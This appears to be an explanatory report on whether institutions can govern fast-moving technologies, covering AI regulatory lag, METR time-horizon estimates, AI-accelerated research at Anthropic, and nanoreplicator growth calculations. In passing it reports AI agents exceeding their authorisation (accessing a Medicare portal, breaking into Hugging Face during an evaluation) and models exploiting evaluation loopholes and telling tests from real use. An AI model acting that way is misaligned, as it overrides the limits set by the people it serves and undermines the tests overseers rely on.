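# Whether human institutions can control fast-moving transformative technologies

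## What the question is and how the argument runs

A transformative technology is one that can change the economy, military power or living conditions as much as the industrial revolution did. Societies have mostly learned to govern technologies by using them, seeing what goes wrong and then writing rules. Some writers doubt that this will work when a technology develops very fast. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised this doubt about machines that learn in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the philosopher Nick Bostrom about threats to human survival in *Existential Risks*, and the legal scholar John McGinnis about the pace of government in *Accelerating AI* (2010). The question is whether human institutions can control such technologies and, if they cannot, whether developers must therefore make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) controllable by design.

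### A rule and the technology it was written for

DeepNude, an application that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a realistic naked one, is a small example of the delay at issue. The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* reported that its neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, found the clothes in an image, masked them by matching skin tone, lighting and shadows, and filled in estimated physical features. The makers withdrew the application in June 2019, a few months after its launch, because of an uproar on social media. *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019) reported their statement that they had "greatly underestimated" demand.

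People kept using the technique after the product was gone. *'Nudify' apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) cites a count by the analysis company Graphika that 24 million people visited undressing websites, which produce fake nude images, in September 2023 alone. In May 2024 the European Union (EU) passed a directive requiring its member states to criminalise making and sharing such images by June 2027. Laws protecting a person's image or reputation already existed, but legislators had written them for an analogue world, and EUobserver's *What is Europe doing about deepfake porn?* explained that their application to synthetic pictures was uncertain.

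The EU banned nudification tools themselves in a revision of its AI Act, after the chatbot Grok had for a time let people generate sexualised pictures of real women, including Sweden's deputy prime minister. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), nearly seven and a half years after DeepNude's makers took their app down.

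The ban is severe on paper. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go straight to court. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the Commission, the EU's executive, wrote to Google, Apple and Meta on the first day to ask what they were doing about such apps. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports a German think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing sites in the EU were still open that day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators who are to enforce the AI Act, fifteen months after the deadline. The first day is early to judge the ban, and the Commission's guidelines on applying it were still a draft.

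Undressing software is far from a transformative technology. It gravely harms the women in the pictures, but it leaves legislators and courts able to act, so the delay did not stop the EU from passing the law. The argument below is about technologies for which a seven-year delay might leave no time to act.

### Institutions and the four senses of control

In this report, an institution is a body or standing arrangement that makes and enforces rules. Legislatures, regulators, courts and treaties count, and so do professional bodies and companies' binding internal rules. The uproar that ended DeepNude does not count, because it bound nobody, and another programmer could offer the same thing the next week. Including companies' own rules makes the claim that institutions are slow much harder to defend than the claim that parliaments are slow, since a company can in principle halt its own project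 in an afternoon.

"Control" is the more slippery word. Someone who asks whether society can control a technology may have any of four things in mind:

- Steering development means influencing which versions of a technology researchers build, in what order and with what safeguards. A public agency that funds one line of research and leaves another alone is steering.
- Limiting use means deciding who may use a technology and for what. The EU ban does this: image generators stay legal, and producing nudes of people without their consent does not.
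- Stopping means halting work on a technology or taking it out of circulation. DeepNude's makers stopped their own product, which turned out to be much easier than stopping the technique.
- Repairing harm means acting afterwards, through compensation, punishment, clean-up and the amendment of whatever rule failed.

A society can have some of these kinds of control without the others. Traffic law limits how people use cars, safety standards steer their design, and insurers and courts repair some of the harm, but no government could now stop people from driving. Whether institutions "control" cars depends on which kind of control one means, and many disagreements about controlling AI come from the same ambiguity.

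Engineers use the word "control" differently again, to mean that a machine does what its designer wanted. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay comparing ideas of human control over machines, begins with Wiener's worry that designers lose this control when a machine that learns carries out its instructions in a way nobody foresaw. The essay then turns to critics who care more about whose needs a technology serves, and ends with the political theorist Langdon Winner, who argues that people can lose control even of a machine that does what they want, by coming to depend on it. Winner's point applies to stopping a technology, since a government may have full legal power to switch a system off but depend on it too heavily to do so. This report's argument uses the designer's kind of control, which concerns the behaviour of the machine itself, only in its last step.

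### The two technologies

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of building products atom by atom with programmable molecular machines. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s, but nobody has yet built a general-purpose machine of this kind. In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, the policy scholar James Hughes (2007) distinguishes this technology from existing nanomaterials, such as very fine particles in coatings. When he wrote, pollution from nanomaterials had already prompted calls for a moratorium, while self-replicating nanorobots were speculative and commonly estimated to be several decades away. The main fear is of the robots. Bostrom describes replicators the size of bacteria that feed on organic matter and could destroy the biosphere, and he expects that such a weapon would be considerably easier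 to develop than a defence. Regulators would struggle to detect production because, unlike a nuclear programme, it would need no rare isotopes or large plants. Even some people who take the technology seriously doubt the danger. Hughes cites the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who estimated that replicators could eat the Earth's living matter in about a week, but also found that runaway replicators would probably starve, burn themselves up or grow slowly enough for people to respond.

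AI, by contrast, is already an industry. "Advanced AI" here means systems that match or exceed humans across most intellectual work. McGinnis uses the older term "strong AI" for machines with the general human capacity for abstract thought and problem solving. He reports a common view that such machines would soon surpass humans, since the processes that produced them could continue to improve them and the machines could help. If that is right, progress in AI speeds up further progress in AI, which is why AI has such a large place in an argument about speed. Unlike most dangerous inventions, an AI system can also choose its own steps towards a goal, so anyone who wants to control it has to consider what the system will do as well as what its users will do with it.

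### The five steps

The argument from slow institutions is a composite, put together from the versions of several writers. It runs as follows.

1. Some technologies go from harmless to decisive faster than institutions respond.
2. The first failure of such a technology may be irreparable, so learning from failure is not enough.
3. Competition and weak verification prevent the competitors from slowing or stopping development.
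4. So people cannot rely on institutions to control such technologies from outside.
5. So developers must design advanced AI to be controllable.

Step 1 compares the speed of a technology with the speed of the institution meant to control it. A technology is "decisive" once it can settle a war, take over a market or do damage on that scale before anyone can respond. The test is whether an institution can act between the first clear warning and the moment when a response comes too late. Wiener made the same comparison when he wrote of a driver whose car may hit the wall before he can react and stop it. Even a fast institution may fail if the technology is faster, though a slow one may do well with a slow technology.

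Step 2 is about what happens when an institution acts too late. With most technologies, people suffer, investigators find the cause and legislators change the rules. Aviation became safe largely by learning from crashes in this way, but the method works only if somebody survives the failure with the means to learn from it. Bostrom denies that this condition holds for what he calls existential risks, which would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Step 2 is somewhat broader, since a failure could be irreparable without killing everyone. For example, a group could use a new weapon to make itself impossible to remove from power.

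Step 3 is that competition and weak verification make it hard to slow a technology's development or forgo it, which is the obvious response to the first two steps. Competition gives companies and states a motive to press on even when each would prefer a slower pace for everyone. Weak verification means that they cannot check whether their rivals are keeping a promise to slow down, so they have little reason to rely on it. The step also covers relinquishment, the decision not to develop a technology, or a branch of it, because it is too dangerous. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment in 2000 out of concern about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics.

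The four senses of control show how step 4 is supposed to follow from the first three steps. Step 2 rules out repair, at least for the worst failures, and step 3 rules out stopping. Step 1 is meant to rule out limits on use, because they arrive after the technology has had its effects. It is less clear that the three steps rule out steering. Rules that come late cannot steer what researchers have already built, but the steps barely address early influence, such as through funding or the habits of a profession. This gap matters because step 5 is itself a proposal for steering.

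Step 5 turns to built-in controls, which are technical features that limit what a technology can do or who can use it, as opposed to rules imposed from outside. Bostrom gives an example from nanotechnology. Engineers could make replicators depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild, so an escaped replicator would run out of feedstock even if no inspector noticed it. The equivalent for AI is controllable AI, meaning a system that its authorised overseers can direct, correct and shut down, and that does not resist them.

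Controllable AI is easy to confuse with aligned AI, which has aims that are good or match what people want, whether or not anyone can overrule it. A benevolent machine that ignored its off switch would be aligned but not controllable. A machine that served a dictator's purposes but stopped on command would be controllable, and whether it was aligned would depend on whose wishes we meant. Earlier writers did not always distinguish the two. Wiener asked for the right purpose in the machine and McGinnis asked for "friendly" AI, and both requests are closer to alignment.

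### What kind of claim each step makes

Steps 1 and 3 are empirical. Historians and political scientists can measure how long legislators took to respond to earlier technologies and look for cases in which rivals agreed to hold back. For technologies that do not exist yet, the evidence has to be indirect, and part of each step is a forecast.

The part of step 2 before the word "so" is also empirical, but direct evidence for its gravest version is impossible to get, because nobody would survive to study such a catastrophe. Bostrom notes that we have never witnessed one. Support has to come from physical models, near misses and smaller failures that were permanent for the people they affected. The part after "so", that learning from failure is not enough, is a short and fairly safe inference from the first part.

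Steps 4 and 5 are inferences, and an inference can fail even when everything before it is true. Step 4 claims that institutions can't be relied on, which is compatible with their sometimes succeeding. A parachutist would likewise reject a parachute that opens nine times in ten, even though it would probably open. How much reliability is enough depends on how bad a failure would be, so step 4 depends heavily on step 2.

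Step 5 does not follow from step 4 alone. It assumes that somebody will build advanced AI, which step 3 may establish. It also assumes that engineers can make such a system controllable and that built-in control would hold where outside rules had not, but neither assumption appears among the five steps. The word "must" adds a value judgement, that people ought to keep the power to overrule their machines.

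### A strong and a weak reading

Step 4 could mean that institutions cannot control such technologies at all (the strong reading), or that they cannot do so without help from features of the technology itself (the weak reading). For instance, a regulator may order a company to shut down a dangerous system, but the order is useless if the system cannot be shut down. Controllable AI is a replacement for outside control on the strong reading and one of its requirements on the weak reading.

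The two readings call for different evidence. A single clear case of an institution controlling a technology as fast and as dangerous as the argument supposes would refute the strong reading. It would not refute the weak reading if the institution had technical help. But the weak reading risks being trivial, since hardly any institution controls anything unaided. Speed limits, for example, depend on brakes and speedometers. To be worth arguing about, the weak reading has to mean that advanced AI will lack the features institutions need to control it unless developers deliberately put them in.

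One can also share the fear behind the argument and reject the strong reading outright. Hughes agrees with Joy that the threats are real and potentially apocalyptic. He thinks relinquishment is impractical, because states and companies will not accept it, and that voluntary self-regulation is inadequate. He proposes transnational agencies with the power to verify that states follow the rules, and sanctions strong enough to compel them. He could accept much of steps 1 to 3 as a description of the institutions of 2007 and still deny that step 4 applies to every institution people might build.

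## Why rules lag behind technology, and how far they lag behind AI

People complained that law lagged behind invention long before anyone had to regulate AI. Step 1 of the argument makes the narrower claim that, for some technologies, the delay lasts until it is too late for an institution to act usefully. The older literature explains what causes the delay, but it supports the general complaint better than this narrower claim.

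### Cultural lag, the Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change* (1922). He distinguished material culture, meaning tools, machines and buildings, from the customs and laws people use to adjust to them. Material culture tends to change first, and the lag is the period of poor fit before customs and laws catch up. Industrial accidents were one of his main examples. By about 1870 American factories were full of fast, dangerous machinery, but injured workers still had to sue their employers under rules suited to small workshops, and they often lost. Most states did not pass workers' compensation laws until after 1910.

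Ogburn made his idea of cultural lag more precise in 1957. He argued that anyone claiming a lag must show that two parts of a culture depend on each other, that they once fitted, that one has since changed more than the other, and that they now fit worse. The second condition is hard to apply to AI. Copyright law once suited the books and pictures it governed, but no law ever suited software agents that act on their own, because such agents didn't exist until recently.

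Cultural lag describes a delay but doesn't explain why people don't start earlier. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, offered an explanation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, engineers can change it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the change. Once the harms are clear, people have built their work and habits around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge noted that a British royal commission on the early motor car considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem. By the time people understood how cars polluted city air, they had laid out whole suburbs for drivers.

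The two halves of the dilemma determine when the period that matters for step 1 starts and ends. The first clear warning comes late if ignorance lasts, and the deadline for a response comes early if people quickly come to depend on the technology. With enough of both, even a fast legislature has no time to act. Collingridge advised people to prefer technologies and decisions that are easy to correct later, rather than to give up on control. His advice is similar in spirit to the built-in control of step 5.

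Ogburn's lag eventually ends, but *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes one that widens, which it calls the pacing problem. Gary Marchant's chapter collects evidence that computing power, gene sequencing and brain imaging have improved exponentially, while American legislatures, agencies and courts now react more slowly than they did some decades ago. Peter French's foreword predicts that the lag will itself grow exponentially if people let it increase, but gives no measurement of it. Marchant's figures for technology are firmer, though counts of transistors or patents measure invention rather than its effects.

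One of Marchant's legal examples concerns ozone, a component of smog. The US Congress wrote ozone cleanup requirements into a statute and tied them to the limit then in force. The same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to revise that limit periodically, and a revision would make the old requirements absurd. Any careful reader could have foreseen this, so bad drafting explains the problem as much as the pace of science does.

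### Where the time goes

Delay builds up in stages, starting with the time it takes someone to notice the harm. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that acts through software tools with little supervision, accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. That delay includes any time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time before the news reached the government. Better monitoring would speed up discovery, and a duty to report would speed up notification. California gives large AI developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. Both laws require reports to the state's own officials, but neither requires developers to tell a foreign government.

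Officials then need evidence that the harm is real and likely to recur. Acting early may entrench a useless rule, while waiting may leave people exposed. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "evidence dilemma". It is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma again, but AI adds a complication that cars never posed. The report says that models now more often tell a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can escape notice until after release.

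The EU's AI Act took a little over three years from the European Commission's proposal on 21 April 2021 to its entry into force on 1 August 2024. Legislators spent part of that time catching up with the technology, adding rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, which the proposal had not covered. A quicker procedure would have produced a law without those rules. American bills face a different obstacle, since each Congress lasts two years and a bill that has not passed by the end must start again.

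After a statute passes, an agency or a standards body usually has to write the details. The AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, and lets companies show that they comply by following technical standards. The standards bodies did not finish on time, which was one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing to postpone the duties.

Companies can also fight a rule in court. After the EPA tightened its ozone limit in 1997, industry groups sued, and the Supreme Court did not settle the main questions until 2001. The Court upheld the agency's power to set the limit but rejected its plan for carrying it out, because the plan sidestepped the statute's older ozone provisions. The careless drafting that Marchant describes had delayed the agency further.

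Enforcement can lag behind a rule that is already binding. Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for breaches until a year later. Several member states had still not named a regulator on the first day of the ban on undressing software.

These stages overlap, and a coming rule may change behaviour before anyone enforces it. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, when most risk management was still voluntary. The time from proposal to enforcement may therefore overstate how long companies take to change their behaviour, or understate it if they keep ignoring a rule after fines become possible.

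### The AI law in force in December 2026

The EU has the most extensive binding law on AI. Its timetable now runs as follows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans on AI practices apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those providers begin |
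| 2 December 2026 | The ban on nudification tools applies |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties on stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products apply (originally 2 August 2027) |

The last two dates come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, days before the first high-risk duties would have applied. The law lengthened the EU's lag by sixteen months for one group of systems and twelve for the other. The slowness was partly a choice, made after companies complained about cost and the standards were not ready.

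The United States has no comparable federal statute. Congress has passed laws on narrow matters, including one on intimate deepfakes in 2025. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported in November 2026 that the administration was encouraging AI companies to police themselves on safety. California's law on the largest developers has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Congress elected in November takes office on 3 January, and any AI bills left unfinished by the current one will lapse.

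China acted sooner than the EU. Its interim rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023, 258 days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They cover services offered to the public but not models that a developer keeps to itself. A regulator that can issue binding rules without a parliamentary fight can evidently act within a year, so AI rules need not take the five years they took in the EU.

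### How much AI changes while a rule is on its way

If a rule takes L days to make and a capability doubles every T days, the capability grows by a factor of roughly 2^(L/T) in that time.

The capability most often used for this purpose is the time horizon. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, defines it on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which the agent should succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has each agent try the same tasks, fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't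 mean that the agent works for two hours.

There are 1,929 days between the proposal of the AI Act and the start of the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Over the full series of models since 2019, the time horizon doubled about every 196.5 days. At that rate, it would double 9.8 times in 1,929 days, growing roughly 900-fold. This result depends heavily on the doubling time and the start date. For models released since 2023, METR (2026) puts the doubling time at 131 days, and more recent estimates are close to four months. The delay can also be counted from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, since the original proposal did not address general-purpose models.

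| Doubling time | From the proposal (1,929 days) | From ChatGPT's release (1,341 days) |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | 9.8 doublings, about 900-fold | 6.8 doublings, about 110-fold |
| 131 days | 14.7 doublings, about 27,000-fold | 10.2 doublings, about 1,200-fold |
| Four months | 15.8 doublings, about 59,000-fold | 11.0 doublings, about 2,100-fold |

The shorter doubling times describe recent models, so applying them to all the years since 2021 exaggerates the increase. They are more useful for projections. If work on a new law began now and took as long as the AI Act, the law would arrive after a 59,000-fold increase, assuming the four-month doubling time held throughout, though nobody can be confident that it would.

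Capability grows exponentially during the delay, so shortening the delay reduces that growth more than proportionally. Halving the 1,929 days would reduce 900-fold growth to 30-fold. Over the 258 days that China needed, a capability on the slower trend grows about 2.5-fold. Over the 84 days of the Medicare case, it grows by about a third on the slower trend and about 60% on the four-month trend.

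The exponent also magnifies errors in the doubling time. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous blogger, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a 10% error could still put the 900-fold figure anywhere from about 490 to 1,900. The horizons of individual models were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way.

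None of this means that AI became 900 times more dangerous, partly because the scale is uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most real work has neither.

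More fundamentally, task length doesn't measure other things that danger depends on, including who can use a system, what safeguards surround it and how well potential victims can defend themselves. DeepNude gravely harmed people although it could do only one thing, while a model that can debug software for a whole day may harm nobody. The number is more useful as a measure of how outdated a legislator's understanding of the technology could be by the time the rule applies.

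### Faster progress at Anthropic, and how much to make of it

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that the doubling time may be getting shorter because AI helps to build AI. From mid-August to late October, METR's researchers examined internal data at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and interviewed its staff, publishing their findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their central estimate that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds their estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration,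 a figure they called very uncertain.

If progress on the index translates into time horizons as it has in the past, doubling the rate of progress halves the time it takes for time horizons to double. If that doubling time fell from four months to two, time horizons would grow 64-fold instead of 8-fold while a rule that takes one year was being made. If AI keeps speeding up its own development, a fixed legislative delay will leave rules steadily further behind.

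The finding is uncertain. The researchers gave a wider plausible range, from 1.3 to 3 times, Infobae reports. They noted that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check and that progress in the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. They also said the figure could be too low, for instance if automating more of the research speeds up progress further. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them about twelve times as productive. The researchers gave these answers very little weight because people answered quickly and individual speed differs from the speed of the whole company.

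Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. KSL reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much progress was accelerating. A regulator who relied on that report would already have been behind on the day it was published.

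A company's own rules run into the same difficulty. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company crosses when AI plausibly makes its progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes from the evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already has. Both readings are defensible because the estimate is 1.9 and the range around it is wide, and this ambiguity limits the threshold's usefulness.

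Tests of less tidy work give more mixed results. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judged in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the new tests' results on tasks that call for judgement. Staff scored evaluations that AI models had designed and considered none useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

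Records of real work at AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own researchers. He finds that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark trend implies tasks more than thirty times as long. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think greater spending and other inputs explain much of Anthropic's acceleration.

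Naam's point about the level of ability is stronger than his point about its growth. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are large gains for seven months, though the agents still failed more often than they succeeded. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% at monitoring training runs to only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Legislators may therefore have more time than the benchmarks suggest, but AI still changes a good deal within one parliamentary year.

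### Whether "law lags" is too general

The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses thinks that describing law as racing after technology is too crude. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she points out that most new technology causes no legal problems. Someone who commits fraud with a new device, for example, is still guilty of fraud. She sorts the problems that do arise into four kinds: a new activity may need a special rule to restrain or encourage it, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, a rule may now cover too much or too little, or a rule may be obsolete because the reason for it has gone. These problems have different remedies, which can't be identified just by saying that law is slow.

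Her criticism counts against much of the pacing literature. In his introduction to the volume that Marchant and colleagues edited, Andrew Askland recalls an older debate about statutes that legislatures fail to update when circumstances change, and technology is only one reason they change. Undressing software involved several of her four problems. Existing laws on image and reputation arguably covered it, so a good part of the delay was due to uncertainty that a few test cases might have resolved without a new statute.

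Bennett Moses's argument does not remove the concern behind step 1. An advocate can drop the general claim and still argue that a few technologies need special rules and that those rules will arrive after the damage. In her terms, this is a claim about the first kind of problem. The advocate then has to identify, for each technology, the missing rule and the date by which it would have to exist, and statistics about transistors cannot establish either.

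### Adoption as a brake

The economist Robin Hanson raises a different doubt, arguing that a society's capacity to adapt also limits how fast it adopts new technology. A hospital cannot use an automated diagnostician until it has retrained staff, reorganised its records and settled who is liable for mistakes. The fear that technology will change society faster than society can adjust is therefore partly confused, since much of the change consists of people adjusting.

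This brake works well only when the people who adopt a technology also bear its harms. The women in DeepNude's pictures had not adopted the application, and their lack of adaptive capacity did not slow it down. Competition also weakens the brake, because a firm may adopt a system it is not ready for if it expects a rival to do so first.

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor developed the most thorough version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so AI could be transformative and still be normal. They distinguish inventing new methods from making products, the adoption of those products, and diffusion, the slow process in which organisations rearrange themselves to benefit. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan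 and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take a similar time, with the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. Institutions would then have time to learn in the ordinary way.

Many people can use AI without using it for much of their work. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. But Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, which amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Firms have since adopted AI at a moderate pace. The share that reported using it in a US Census Bureau survey rose from 18% to 22% within eight months.

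AI seems to be spreading through most of the economy much as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, although a four-point rise in eight months is quick compared with electrification. AI companies are an exception. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at list prices, 62% more than in September. An AI laboratory has few of the features that slow adoption in a hospital. Its staff understand the tools and can change their own procedures, and no regulator has to approve a new way of writing code. If AI speeds up AI research, it does so inside a few organisations where the usual obstacles to adoption are weakest.

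### Which speed matters for which harm

Harms that come from widespread use, such as job losses and the gradual dependence on machines that Winner described, develop only as fast as the technology spreads. Legislators therefore have years to respond, and the EU's postponement of its high-risk duties probably does the least damage here. The second half of Collingridge's dilemma is the greater danger, because people notice the trend early but reversing it gets steadily harder.

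Other harms need only a few users and begin when a product becomes available. A cyberattacker can use AI to harm a victim even though four in five firms have yet to adopt it. Undressing software was another example. Regulators have to be ready for such harms when the product is released, and adoption statistics don't show how long they have to prepare.

A third group of harms can follow directly from invention, without any product. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had bought or deployed the agents for that purpose. "AI as Normal Technology" offers little reassurance about such harms, because its argument is mostly about what happens after a model leaves the laboratory.

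Existing law covers this last group least. The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and the Chinese rules exempt services that are not open to the public. California is a partial exception, because it requires large developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Step 1 is therefore most plausible for dangerous systems that developers have not yet released, because usually only the company itself can act within days, through its own rules or a voluntary pause. The step is much weaker for the effects of AI on ordinary workplaces, where the 900-fold figure does not measure the relevant speed.

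## Molecular nanotechnology as the first test of the argument

People applied most of the argument from slow institutions to molecular nanotechnology before they applied it to AI. They also proposed responses ranging from a ban to a global inspectorate, and enough time has passed to check some of their forecasts.

### Drexler's assemblers

Drexler set out his proposal in *Engines of Creation* (1986), later reissued as *Engines of Creation 2.0*. He complained that industry still handles atoms in "unruly herds". A chemist mixes and heats trillions of molecules and relies on enough of them combining correctly. Drexler wanted machines that would place each molecule where the designer intended.

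Drexler called such a machine an assembler. In his description, quoted by Freitas and Merkle (2004) in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, it is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a molecular tape, conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm moves each one into place, where a chemical reaction bonds it to the product. The arm is about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it could move back and forth faster by about the same factor, but Drexler assumed only a million operations a second, roughly the rate of a fast enzyme. The main reason for thinking the idea possible is that living cells already build things from molecules in a similar way.

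An assembler that can build almost anything can also build another assembler. Drexler estimated that a machine able to copy itself, with several arms, a tape reader and a simple computer, would need fewer than 150 million atoms. He raised this to a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes.

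One such replicator working alone would make 36 copies in ten hours. But the copies also make copies, so the population doubles every 1,000 seconds and reaches 2^(t/1,000) after t seconds. Ten hours (36,000 seconds) allows 36 doublings, which produce about 69 billion replicators.

Those 69 billion machines would be easy to miss, because if they consisted mostly of carbon, they would together weigh little more than a milligram. They would reach a tonne after about 18 hours. A regulator who noticed them then would have eleven hours, or 40 more doublings, before they weighed more than a trillion tonnes, roughly the weight of all the carbon in living things.

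The calculation assumes that the replicators never run short of anything. Drexler imagined them in a bottle of chemicals, and Freitas and Merkle reproduce a similar sketch in which the replicators work only in a special chemical bath. Growth in a bottle stops when the chemicals run out, so to cause a disaster the replicators would have to use materials found outdoors. Drexler thought engineers could build replicators that did this, and that these replicators might spread like pollen and destroy the biosphere within days, "at least if we make no preparation".

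Drexler's calculation starts with a finished replicator, so it excludes the time engineers need to build the first one. A government can use all of that time to prepare. Although no legislature can respond in days, the example therefore supports step 1 less well than it seems to.

### How waste heat changes the timetable

Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000) was the first quantitative study of the danger of "ecophagy," his word for replicators eating the living environment. He began with a machine that copies itself in 100 seconds and found that, if nothing stopped them, its descendants could convert the biosphere in about two hours.

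He then considered what would slow the replicators down. If they drifted on the wind from a single point, they would need about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker could cut this to six hours by releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites. Living matter contains little sulphur compared with the designs of the time, and waiting for enough of it could slow copying by a factor of up to 41. A clever designer might get around this limit by using less sulphur, but heat is harder to get around.

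Freitas took from Drexler an estimate that building a kilogram of product would release about 100 megajoules (MJ) of waste heat, five times what a kilogram of wood gives off when it burns. Converting the whole biosphere would therefore release about 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The shortest possible time for the last doubling, in seconds, is roughly

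t = E / (2.8 × 10^7 × T^4 − 1.75 × 10^17)

where E is the waste heat in joules and T is the surface temperature in kelvins. The number subtracted at the end is the heat from sunlight, which the planet has to radiate anyway. The faster the replicators work, the hotter the planet becomes.

| Surface temperature | Last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C | 19 months | 14 hours |
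| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C | 12 days | 17 minutes |
| 227°C | 3.5 days | 5 minutes |

In this simplified model the Earth would be at 8°C without replicators, so the first row represents a warming of 4°C. Freitas thought that climate monitors would notice that much warming almost at once. His best-known figure, about 20 months for the destruction of the biosphere, comes from this row. The figure is, if anything, too short, because by his own formula the earlier doublings that heat slows down would take about another 20 months, for a total of more than three years. At 100 MJ per kilogram, the "week" that Hughes attributes to him would require a surface far hotter than boiling water.

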